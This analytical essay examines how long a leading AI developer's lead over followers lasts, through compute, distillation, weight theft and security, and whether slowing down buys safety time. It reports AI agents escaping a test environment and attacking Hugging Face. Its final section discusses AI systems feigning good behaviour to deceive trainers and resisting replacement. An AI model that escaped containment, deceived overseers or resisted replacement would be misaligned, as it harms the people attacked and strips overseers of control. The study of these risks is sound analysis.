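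Companies and governments have made several promises since 2024, though none amounts to level 5. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed around the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers pledged to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats to protect unreleased weights. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they secure such weights but lets them choose the level of protection.

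Nevo goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calling for a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the United States could reach the top level if doing so became strategically important. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of a technical standard for that level. Some of the measures would take years to prepare, so a developer that waits until its models are dangerous may start too late.

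### How much security slows followers

No published study seems to isolate the effect of security on how fast followers catch up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly do not try to quantify the impact of theft. This is hard to study because companies may not detect or disclose thefts, and because followers gain from distillation, hiring and rented chips at the same time.

By the figures Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year and larger training runs multiply it by about five, for a combined factor of about 15. A follower that stole a full year's worth of a leader's unpublished methods, and could use all of them, would triple its effective compute. By the formula for the time lead, that is roughly ln 3 / ln 15 of a year, or about five months. The threefold figure leaves out post-training, so the true gain could be larger,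 but a follower usually learns many of a leader's methods in other ways within a year, which reduces the gain from theft. A single theft would help only once, but a spy who stayed in place could keep the follower close by continuing to pass on new methods.

The evidence on stolen weights is indirect. If a Chinese company had openly offered a stolen frontier model, the gap between Chinese and American models would have closed overnight, but on Epoch AI's index it never fell below four months between 2023 and the end of 2025. A stolen model that a government used in secret would not appear on any index.

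## What lengthens a lead, and how the forces add up

Followers can copy methods, distil models, download weights, hire staff and steal secrets, yet every model that has led Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. The main reason is compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that compute matters more than anything else in determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

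A company with more chips can run more experiments as well as larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of the models it released. Followers can skip many of the leader's failed experiments, but the leader finds out first what works and can use a new method for months before anyone else has it. More chips also let a company serve more customers, whose payments help buy more chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI.

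Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, examined whether China has other advantages that could make up for scarce chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power is of little use for AI without advanced chips and memory. Chinese companies hold a lot of domestic data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so developers in both countries start by training on much the same internet. Talent hasn't returned to China in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

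### A 13-month lead from compute alone

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the 16-fold compute advantage of the top American developers should put them about 13 months ahead of their Chinese counterparts, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. IFP also estimated, from sparse evidence that includes DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation lets the Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the average lag of seven months on Epoch AI's index.

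80,000 Hours likens the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. With that figure, the whole estimate fits into one formula. Let R be the leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's, C the multiple of chips that copying is worth to the follower, and d the months of lead that each doubling of compute brings. Then

lag = d × (log₂ R − log₂ C).

A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so a 13-month lead makes d, the number of months per doubling, 3.25. If copying is worth as much as having four times the chips, it is worth two doublings, or 6.5 months.

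This value of d agrees with other evidence. By the earlier formula for the time lead, T = ln R / ln m, a 16-fold advantage gives 13 months if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use growth rates that come to about 15-fold a year, which would give a little over 12 months.

All three inputs are uncertain. Sources differ on what R measures. ChinaTalk describes the 16 as a ratio of the AI compute that developers have access to, while Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, calls it an advantage in training compute. The two ratios may differ because a follower can put a larger share of its chips into one model. If R were 10, compute alone would give a lead of 10.8 months, and the lag after distillation would be 4.3 months. If R were 100, the top of the range that Alibaba's Lin Junyang gave, the lag would be about 15 months. That is longer than any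 lag that Epoch AI has measured between the two countries, so either R is smaller than 100 or chips matter less than IFP supposes.

The value of d depends on a past relationship that may not hold. Developers improved their methods and data at the same time as they added chips, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. If better methods become available to everyone faster than IFP assumed, a follower needs less time to make up for each missing doubling of chips, and d falls.

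For C, Ho also guesses that distillation is worth several times the compute. But his guess and IFP's estimate both draw on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The table shows the lag in months for different values of C and d, with R fixed at 16.

| What copying is worth | Each doubling of compute worth 2 months | 3.25 months (IFP) | 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
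| Nothing | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Twice the chips | 6 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| Four times the chips | 4 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Eight times the chips | 2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

A lag of about six months fits IFP's figures, but it would also fit if compute mattered much less and copying were worth only as much as doubling the chips. If each doubling of compute were worth 4.5 months, copying would have to be worth about six times the chips to give the same lag. The match between IFP's remainder and the measured lag therefore shows that IFP's estimate is possible, but not that IFP has the sizes of the compute and distillation effects right.

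The measured fall in the compute needed to catch up offers a partial check. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the fall at 16 times a year at the median and 60 times on a weighted average. At those rates, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need to wait 12 months or 8 months, respectively, to catch up. The rates already include whatever followers gain from distillation, so subtracting another 6.5 months would count that gain twice. They leave out any growth in the follower's own chips, which would shorten the wait.

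### How much copying is worth

Ho considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up, and doubts that they are enough even together. It could reproduce the leaders' methods or train on their models' outputs, but he expects neither to make up for a tenfold gap. It could also invent better methods faster than the leaders do. Having little compute may push such developers towards risky ideas that save it, but they need compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and the leaders can pay more for talent. The Transformer, scaling laws (the regular relationship between compute and performance) and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

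Ho's argument is compatible with a lag of only a few months. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and copying makes that compute four times as effective, the leader still has 2.5 times as much effective compute. If effective compute doubles every 3.25 months, the follower stays 4.3 months behind.

ChinaTalk thinks IFP's figure for distillation understates what followers gain overall. It prefers the term "drafting", from the way a cyclist saves energy by riding just behind another. Besides distilling leaders' models, a follower a few months behind can buy older training environments cheaply, adopt methods leaders have already proven, and pick up secrets. ChinaTalk therefore thinks the total gain from following exceeds 6.5 months.

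But that larger figure is hard to reconcile with the same article's estimate of the American lead. Its author adds about two months to the lead because American companies hold their best models back for longer, which makes the real lead about nine months. If compute alone produces a 13-month lead, all kinds of copying together shorten it by only four months. For copying to shorten the lead by more than 6.5 months, compute and the leaders' other advantages would have to produce a lead of over 15 months.

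Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. If the tests with secret questions are the better measure, copying recovers only three to five of IFP's 13 months.

Developers disagree about distillation because they disagree about what it transfers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that can distil the results benefits from that training without repeating it. The article also reports that researchers put Chinese AI about three to six months behind, and that Saif Khan of the Centre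 for Technology & Statecraft estimates the gap could almost double without distillation.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, disputes this. The author argues that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a start, and that the large gains come later, when the model is trained on problems whose answers a computer can check. Chan similarly told a congressional committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress.

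Both sides could be right about different skills. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert describes the benefits of distillation as very uneven. A developer with no training pipeline for a skill can improve enormously by distilling a model that has the skill, but gains much less where it already trains well. Using a single value of C for all capabilities is therefore a simplification.

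### What chip controls and distillation defences could add

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much policy could lengthen the lag. Ending distillation completely would add 6.5 months by IFP's figures. Halving Chinese developers' compute would add another 3.25 months. They are vulnerable to such a loss because 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. Together, the two measures would bring the lag to a little over 16 months.

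Anthropic proposes both measures. Its goal is a lead of 12 to 24 months, and the lower end looks attainable if the measures work almost perfectly. A 24-month lead would require the leaders to have about 170 times the followers' compute, even with no copying. If distillation defences only halved the value of copying, so that it was worth doubling the followers' chips instead of quadrupling them, they would add 3.25 months to the lead.

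Any such increase would also be gradual. A follower never loses the capability it already has, so its lag can grow by at most one month per month, and it grows that fast only if the follower makes no progress. Going from 6.5 months to 16 would take at least 9.5 months, and much longer if Chinese developers kept improving. A developer that needs a longer lead by a particular date therefore needs the controls in place well before then.

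Cutting off distillation would hurt independent Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai more than it would hurt a company like ByteDance. Interconnected, a blog on the technology business, argues that the independent developers distil because they are desperate for good data, while developers inside large technology groups can use data from their sister companies.

Cutting followers off from distillation might eventually help them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. But the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to overtake the leaders. If he is right, a ban that Washington imposed on everyone would push Chinese developers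 towards original research. That research would take years to produce results, and the developers would still be short of chips for experiments.

### The measures of late 2026

The autumn of 2026 looks like a test of these estimates, because several forces that should lengthen the American lead coincided. Leading companies strengthened their defences against distillation, the United States restricted Chinese developers' access to rented chips, and American companies released strong new models.

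Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, using data up to 1 September, estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind. The later projection of up to nine months cannot have come true by early December. By Mozilla's measure, even if Chinese progress had stopped completely on 1 September, the lag would have grown by one month each month, to about 7.4 months on 1 December, and would not have reached nine months before January 2027.

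New releases changed the rankings before the other measures could have had much effect. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had passed it. Anthropic described its stronger defences in October, and the rule on rented chips took effect in late November.

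Such releases affect a measured lag only gradually, but they immediately increase the time a follower will need to catch up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the anonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both for July. Kimi K3 matched what American companies had released 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But Anthropic had already announced the much stronger Mythos Preview in April, and on past trends Moonshot and Z.ai would need until late December to match it, almost nine months after its announcement. These dates are rough because the analyst estimated both models' scores.

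Even if the lag grows over the winter, nobody will be able to attribute the growth to one cause. The causes overlap in time, and developers need months to train a model, so Chinese models released in November mostly reflect data and chips from before the new measures. A change in the Artificial Analysis index also moved Chinese models down slightly. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with the American companies' hidden reasoning. This suggests the defences have some effect, but not how many months they add to the lag.

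Comparing companies over the next year would be more informative than comparing countries. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips but allegedly relied on distillation, so better defences against distillation should hurt it more than the rental rule does. ByteDance rents American chips abroad but has forbidden its staff to distil outside models, so the rental rule should hurt it more than those defences do. If DeepSeek falls behind and ByteDance does not, distillation probably mattered more than rented chips. If both fall behind at the same rate as every other Chinese developer, the American releases are a more likely explanation. This comparison would depend on whether ByteDance's staff obey the ban and whether customers of foreign data centres can hide who they are.

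### Automated research and private progress

Compute lengthens a lead partly because it is used for research. If AI systems did most of the research, a leader could use its chips to run more and better researchers than its rivals have, and its progress would depend much less on ideas that everyone shares. In Kokotajlo's model, most new ideas are public, so a time lead shrinks when progress speeds up. Automated research could instead lengthen the lead if the ideas stay inside the company.

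For example, suppose a leader is 6.5 months ahead and its AI systems then double its pace for a year. The size of its lead at the end of that year depends on how much of the speed-up reaches the follower.

| Share of the speed-up that reaches the follower | Measured lag after a year | Time the follower then needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 months | 18.5 months |
| Half | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |
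| All | 3.3 months | 3.3 months |

If the follower gets none of the speed-up, it falls much further behind than the measured lag suggests. If it gets the full speed-up, the lead halves.

The effect could be much larger than this. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They could then speed up progress through better software alone, without waiting for new chip factories. In Forethought's model, such a speed-up would have about a 60% chance of compressing three or more years of progress into one year or less, and about a 20% chance of compressing ten or more. If the leader made three years of progress in a year while the follower kept its old pace, a 6.5-month lead would grow to more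 than 30 months.

Epoch AI's Phil Trammell doubts that having many virtual researchers would be enough on its own. In *AI software progress*, a collection of Epoch's research, he points out that millions of them would still have to divide up their work, coordinate and combine the results. If they can't do that well, adding more of them speeds up research very little.

Developers already delegate a growing share of their research to AI. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though the ratings call for caution because the company's own models made them. Epoch AI reports that at OpenAI, collaborators on the Codex programming tool merged code that would have taken very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

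These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A twofold speed-up would require AI to take over at least half the work, unless it also helped people with their share. So it is unsurprising that Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold speed-up in its September 2026 system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks. AI's share had grown quickly, though, and may soon reach half.

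Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was too weak to sustain itself. For research to keep accelerating on its own, each improvement in AI has to make the next one come sooner, even as the easy ideas run out. Otherwise, AI gives research a boost that levels off. Such a boost can still lengthen a lead if only the leader has it, but it would not let the leader pull away indefinitely.

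Followers also get AI systems that can do research. Chinese developers, like OpenAI and Anthropic, say that their own models already speed up their work, according to The Decoder. On KernelBench, a test of writing efficient code for AI chips, scaling01 put Kimi K3 level with Anthropic's Fable 5. Efficient code lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, which matters most when it is short of them. Chinese developers can also use American models for research while they have access, and *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) counts this help among the capabilities that China gets from the United States.

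This diffusion would limit how long the leader keeps its advantage, but not remove it. If followers get equally good AI researchers six months later, the leader will have had six months of faster progress. Followers would also have fewer chips to run those researchers on. For this reason, Ho thinks AI research assistance could widen the gap between companies even if the ratio of their compute stays fixed. In April 2026 he judged the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though he thought that would probably change within a few years.

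The leader can delay diffusion by keeping its best research model to itself. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. But the longer a company keeps such a model private, the more a single theft would be worth to its rivals.

The timing of automation also affects which country would benefit. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts that if AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably get there first and improve mainly through software. If automation takes until 2045, it considers China and the United States about equally likely to lead. By then, progress may depend more on how fast a country can build chips and factories, and China might be better at that. The authors call the note rough and say they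 have limited confidence in it.

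## Whether a temporary lead buys useful safety time

A leader that is nine months ahead can't safely spend all nine months on safety work. It doesn't know exactly how close its rivals are, and if one of them gets near, it needs time to notice and speed up again. What remains after allowing for both is its usable lead:

usable lead = measured lag + h_L − h_F − u − a.

As before, h_L and h_F are how long the leader and the follower keep their models private before release. The margin u covers mistakes about rivals, such as not knowing about a strong model that a Chinese company has kept secret, and a is the time the leader needs to react.

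ChinaTalk estimates a nine-month lead over China, which already accounts for unreleased models. If the leader sets aside two months for mistakes and two more to restart a large training run, its usable lead is five months. Both allowances are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured either. Two months is a short time for a restart, though, because Epoch AI's illustration of a follower allowed three months just to train a new model.

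### How much time slowing down buys

Suppose the leader slows to a fraction v of its normal speed while the follower moves at a fraction f of that same speed. If the lead is L months, it shrinks by f − v months every month, so the follower draws level after L / (f − v) months. During that time the leader covers ground that would have taken it only v times as long at full speed. The difference is the time gained:

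time gained = L(1 − v) / (f − v).

If the leader has a nine-month lead and slows to half speed, a follower that keeps its normal pace catches up after 18 months. The leader makes nine months' worth of progress in that time, so slowing down gives it nine extra months. If the follower slows to three quarters of normal speed because it has less to copy, it takes 36 months to catch up and the leader gains 18. These figures are illustrations, as are those in the table, which gives the months gained at other speeds.

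| Leader's speed | Follower at full speed | Follower at three quarters | Follower at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Half | 9 | 18 | The lead doesn't run out |
| Three quarters | 9 | The lead doesn't run out | The lead doesn't run out |

If the follower keeps its normal pace, the extra time the leader gains equals its lead, however much it slows down. With a nine-month lead, it can stop for nine months or run at half speed for 18 before the follower catches up. Half speed may be better for safety research, because researchers can study somewhat stronger models along the way. If the usable lead is five months instead of nine, every figure in the table falls by four ninths.

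The outcome depends mostly on how much the follower slows down. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones if they couldn't follow them closely. If the leader stopped, the follower would gradually lose that benefit, since it would have less left to copy as it caught up. Closing a seven-month gap could then take up to 13 or 14 months. For a nine-month gap, the same reasoning gives up to 15 or 16 months, a little less than the 18 in the example. In Gan's model, a follower also needs twice as long when the leader halts, but both estimates rest on thin evidence, so the doubling is only plausible.

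If a leader has already blocked distillation, its followers start further behind, but they also lose less when it slows down, so the leader can't count the same gain twice.

### Amodei's limit and Anthropic's policy

The best-known argument that relies on a lead in this way comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. He thought proposals to pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

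Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had started to speed up the development of its successors, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels would greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

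He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies then agree to limit the pace of AI development, and that governments finally seek agreement with authoritarian states. In a passage Qian quotes, he says democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects that kept going would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep that lead as large as possible, for "breathing room".

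His limit matches the case in the table's left-hand results column, where the follower doesn't slow down. It doesn't fit well with his hope for a year or two. He later says, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, slowing down could gain them a year at most, and less if they keep a margin for error. A second year would require Chinese developers to slow down too, whether because they had less to copy or fewer chips, or because China agreed to it.

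Anthropic applies a similar idea to itself in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if it lacked the required safeguards. Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

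In the version in force since July, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has doubled the pace of progress.

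The appendix with this promise doesn't define "significant" in months, so Anthropic decides when its lead no longer counts. The condition also covers every competitor, so a long lead over China wouldn't trigger the promise while Google or OpenAI was close. American companies have overtaken one another so often that the condition would seldom have held recently. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic also promises to match them, delaying if necessary. If a close rival is careless about safety, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

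### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares two ways the United States might slow down. Companies could accept limits on what they use to develop AI, such as compute or automated research, or they could keep building at full speed but hold finished models back longer for testing. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting inputs would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it, and that delaying releases would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it.

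Limiting compute shortens a lead less than it might seem to, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. By IFP's figures, each doubling of compute advances progress by about 3.25 months. If American developers halved the compute they put into new models, a nine-month lead would shrink to about 5.75 months, and a cut of three quarters would shrink it to about 2.5 months. After either cut, progress would return to its usual pace as long as compute kept growing as before. Capping new models at a fixed share of compute therefore causes a one-time delay, and a leader that wanted a continuing slowdown would have to keep lowering the share.

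Limits on automated research differ because they slow the leader more as AI gets better at research. If AI had doubled the leader's pace, giving it up would halve that pace. A follower that kept using its own AI for research might then move faster than the leader. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a milder limit that Amodei proposed in November. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work.

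If a company produced such a model every six months and lost the whole waiting period each time, it would run at two thirds to three quarters of full speed. A nine-month lead would then last 27 to 36 months, even if followers kept their pace. The actual loss would be smaller, since people and older models would continue the research during the wait.

If companies only delayed releases, followers would lose access to the newest models. ChinaTalk supposes that following closely is worth about six months to Chinese developers and that American companies hold their models for an extra six months. Followers would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two sides might hardly change. But testers would be comparing Chinese models with older American ones. If Chinese developers continued at their old pace, the measured lag would fall from seven months to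 about one, while the true lag stayed at nine. Officials who watched only public scores might end the delay because they thought it had lost the race.

A release delay also fails to prevent dangers that arise before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's test environment, and a longer wait before selling the model would not have stopped them. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, applies inside the company. ChinaTalk suggests combining release delays with limits on inputs, which would cover dangers before and after release but cost the companies more. The publication expects them to lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

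In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack argues that America's main advantage is its compute, which he puts at nine times China's, and that a lead of a few months matters less. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American company could therefore match its counterpart's speed with less than a third of its own compute and spend the rest on safety and security.

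This helps explain how a follower can keep pace now and still struggle to overtake. Copying makes up for its slower research while it is behind, but as it draws level it has to rely on its own research. However, the calculation compares one Chinese developer with the American leader. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. Four Chinese developers of that size would together have slightly more compute than the American leader.

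Parrack also doubts that a slower pace would lose a company much time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This evidence from one company over one summer shows that accidents cause significant delays, but not how many of them a slower company would avoid.

### How large a lead is enough

Qian objects that nobody says when the lead will be large enough to start slowing down. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States should tighten export controls and measures against distillation so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She infers from the policies that the answer is "the larger, the better", and warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

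She thinks the anxiety comes less from measured capabilities than from misleading stories about China's advantages in talent, data and electricity. American officials have cited short leads as a reason for haste. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts", and notes that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins".

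The formula can answer part of Qian's question if somebody first says how much safety time they want. To gain S months, a leader needs a usable lead of

L = S(f − v) / (1 − v).

Twelve months of safety time requires a lead of twelve months if followers keep their pace, or six if the leader runs at half speed and followers at three quarters. Allowing four more months for mistakes and reaction time raises the true lead needed to 16 or 10 months. ChinaTalk's nine months falls a little short of the 10 needed in the easier case. Two years of safety time requires a true lead of 28 or 16 months. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months is therefore sensible, though reaching it could take years.

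Waiting for an ideal lead makes less sense if safety work has diminishing returns, as it does in Gan's model. There, five months of safety work removes about a third of the danger, a year removes nearly two thirds, and 24 months removes about 86%, so a leader with only five usable months still has a good reason to use them. But nobody has measured how quickly safety work reduces danger in practice. If a safety method protects nobody until researchers have finished it, five months might achieve almost nothing.

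Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead on, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and how China would react if America had the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If China responded with a crash programme or a sustained attempt at theft, f would rise just as the leader slowed down.

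In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls for stronger safety measures than Amodei proposes. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, particularly because catching up would not enable China to push the frontier much further. If he is right, f would fall sharply near the end and the United States could slow down for longer without losing its lead.

### The rival next door

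The lead over China matters only after American companies stop racing each other. Amodei's November essay says the gap between leading American companies is rarely more than a few months, and based on public scores it is two months or less. An American rival probably relies much less on copying the leader than a Chinese developer does, so f is close to 1. A company that slowed down alone would gain about two months, which would leave no usable lead after allowing for mistakes and reaction time.

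*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, sets out a framework for legislation and the steps the company had already taken to slow down. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

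A six-week delay is long relative to a two-month lead. Anthropic may lose less than six weeks of progress, because it can presumably keep improving its existing models in the meantime. Diario TI reports that Amodei described the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the delay shows that a leading company can choose to give up some time, but not that it will do so again when a rival is about to pass it.

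Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough, since a single company that refused to comply could put the public at risk. Under his framework, which would apply only to frontier companies, regulators could stop a company from training or releasing a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to caps on compute but proposes no values for the thresholds. In September he said that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

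Any such arrangement works only if companies can tell that their rivals have slowed down. Embedded evaluators would help, but thezvi argues that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company that doubts that its rivals have slowed down has to keep a larger margin u, which leaves it less time for safety. If a law held all the American leaders to the same pace, the relevant lead would be the national one, which ChinaTalk considers large enough for the United States to regulate without an agreement with China.

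### What a few months can do

Even a well-used lead ends when a follower reaches the same capability. If that follower is less careful or releases its model's weights, the lead has only delayed the danger. A leader that spent the extra months making its own model safe hasn't made the follower's model any safer. The delay helps other people only if they can use the time before the follower catches up.

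A temporary lead can provide useful safety time in computer security. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for cyber defenders to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities from open models without the same safeguards. AISI estimated in July that defenders have four to seven months.

The window exists even if the leader never slows down, and each advance at the frontier opens a new one, whereas a pause uses up the lead. But defenders can't use the whole lag. Suppose they get access a month after a new model's release and need three months to find the flaws, repair them and persuade users to install the repairs. If the lag is seven months, they finish three months before the open model arrives. If it is four months, they finish just as it arrives. These delays are illustrative, and they would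 differ greatly between a cloud company and a hospital with old equipment. Defenders gain time if they can use a closed model before its public release.

Defensive work also suits a short window because it divides into many small jobs. A company that runs out of time halfway still benefits from the flaws it has fixed. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that Amodei called the scale representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Anthropic has unusually good access to models and engineers, so other organisations would probably work more slowly.

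Security work inside AI companies can protect the lead. Parrack argues that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if another state can take most of it overnight by stealing weights or secret methods, and he lists time to prevent such theft as one benefit of slowing down. If he is right, security should come first, because a theft halfway through a slowdown would end the remaining safety time.

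AISI's estimate covers only cyber skills, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about other capabilities. Some dangers take much longer than a few months to prepare for, and it isn't clear what outsiders could fix in advance to guard against loss of control over an AI system.

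## Why several developers might learn more about safety than one, and why they might not

A lead gives one developer time to study its own systems before a rival catches up. Gradual progress may also improve safety by letting several developers build similar systems at about the same time and learn from one another's mistakes while those systems are still too weak to do irreparable harm. If this works, close followers add to safety knowledge as well as competitive pressure.

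### Learning from weaker systems

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano expected a slow takeoff to leave time, though only a few years, to try different approaches to safety. He later defended learning by trial against Yudkowsky, who argues that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try because they won't survive a failure. Christiano agrees that there is only one such try, but in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" he objects that Yudkowsky often writes as if nobody could learn anything from earlier failures. Researchers can already build small-scale models of alignment failures, and he thinks they can study in advance how an AI might behave well just to deceive its trainers. He also doubts that the weaker systems that come first would hide what they can do, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things.

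OpenAI bases its release policy on a similar view. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment and now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI came in a jump, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, which OpenAI calls "iterative deployment". A comment on *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company's claim that steady progress gives the world feedback on risks and guides research into safety measures for the next generation. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that internal use of a model had exposed failures its tests had missed, and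 said this reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

A single developer could do all of this. Several developers learn more only if they find different flaws, for example because they use different methods or sell to different customers, and if they tell one another what they find.

### When failures teach something

Developers can learn only from failures they notice. Yudkowsky expects an AI that can hide most but not all of its intentions to behave well until it can hide them all, so its operators would learn nothing. But one reader of Christiano's post suggested that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them.

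Developers also have to be able to recover from the failure. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano imagines a world with 10 billion people and 100 billion human-level AI systems that do nearly all the work. If people then discovered that the systems had the wrong goals, they would have nobody else to do the work, and the systems could stop any attempt to replace them. The world could reach this point gradually, without any single release that looked fatal, so developers can't always reverse small steps.

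The transition may also be too short for much learning. Christiano told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. If developers need, say, six months to notice, understand and fix a failure, that allows two to ten rounds of learning. Christiano thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that the gap is only a month, which isn't enough for one round. Additional developers can run more experiments in each round, but they can't shorten a round that depends on training a new model.

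Lessons from weak systems must also apply to stronger ones. Christiano thinks many will, because developers train their systems continuously as capability rises, so their methods don't have to keep working through one drastic leap. But he also thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it until it is too late. The reader who hoped for clumsy deception disagreed, since nobody could use an AI to run a power grid if it kept doing unsafe things. Both may be right about different flaws, because customers will complain about an AI that damages a power grid but not about behaviour they never see.

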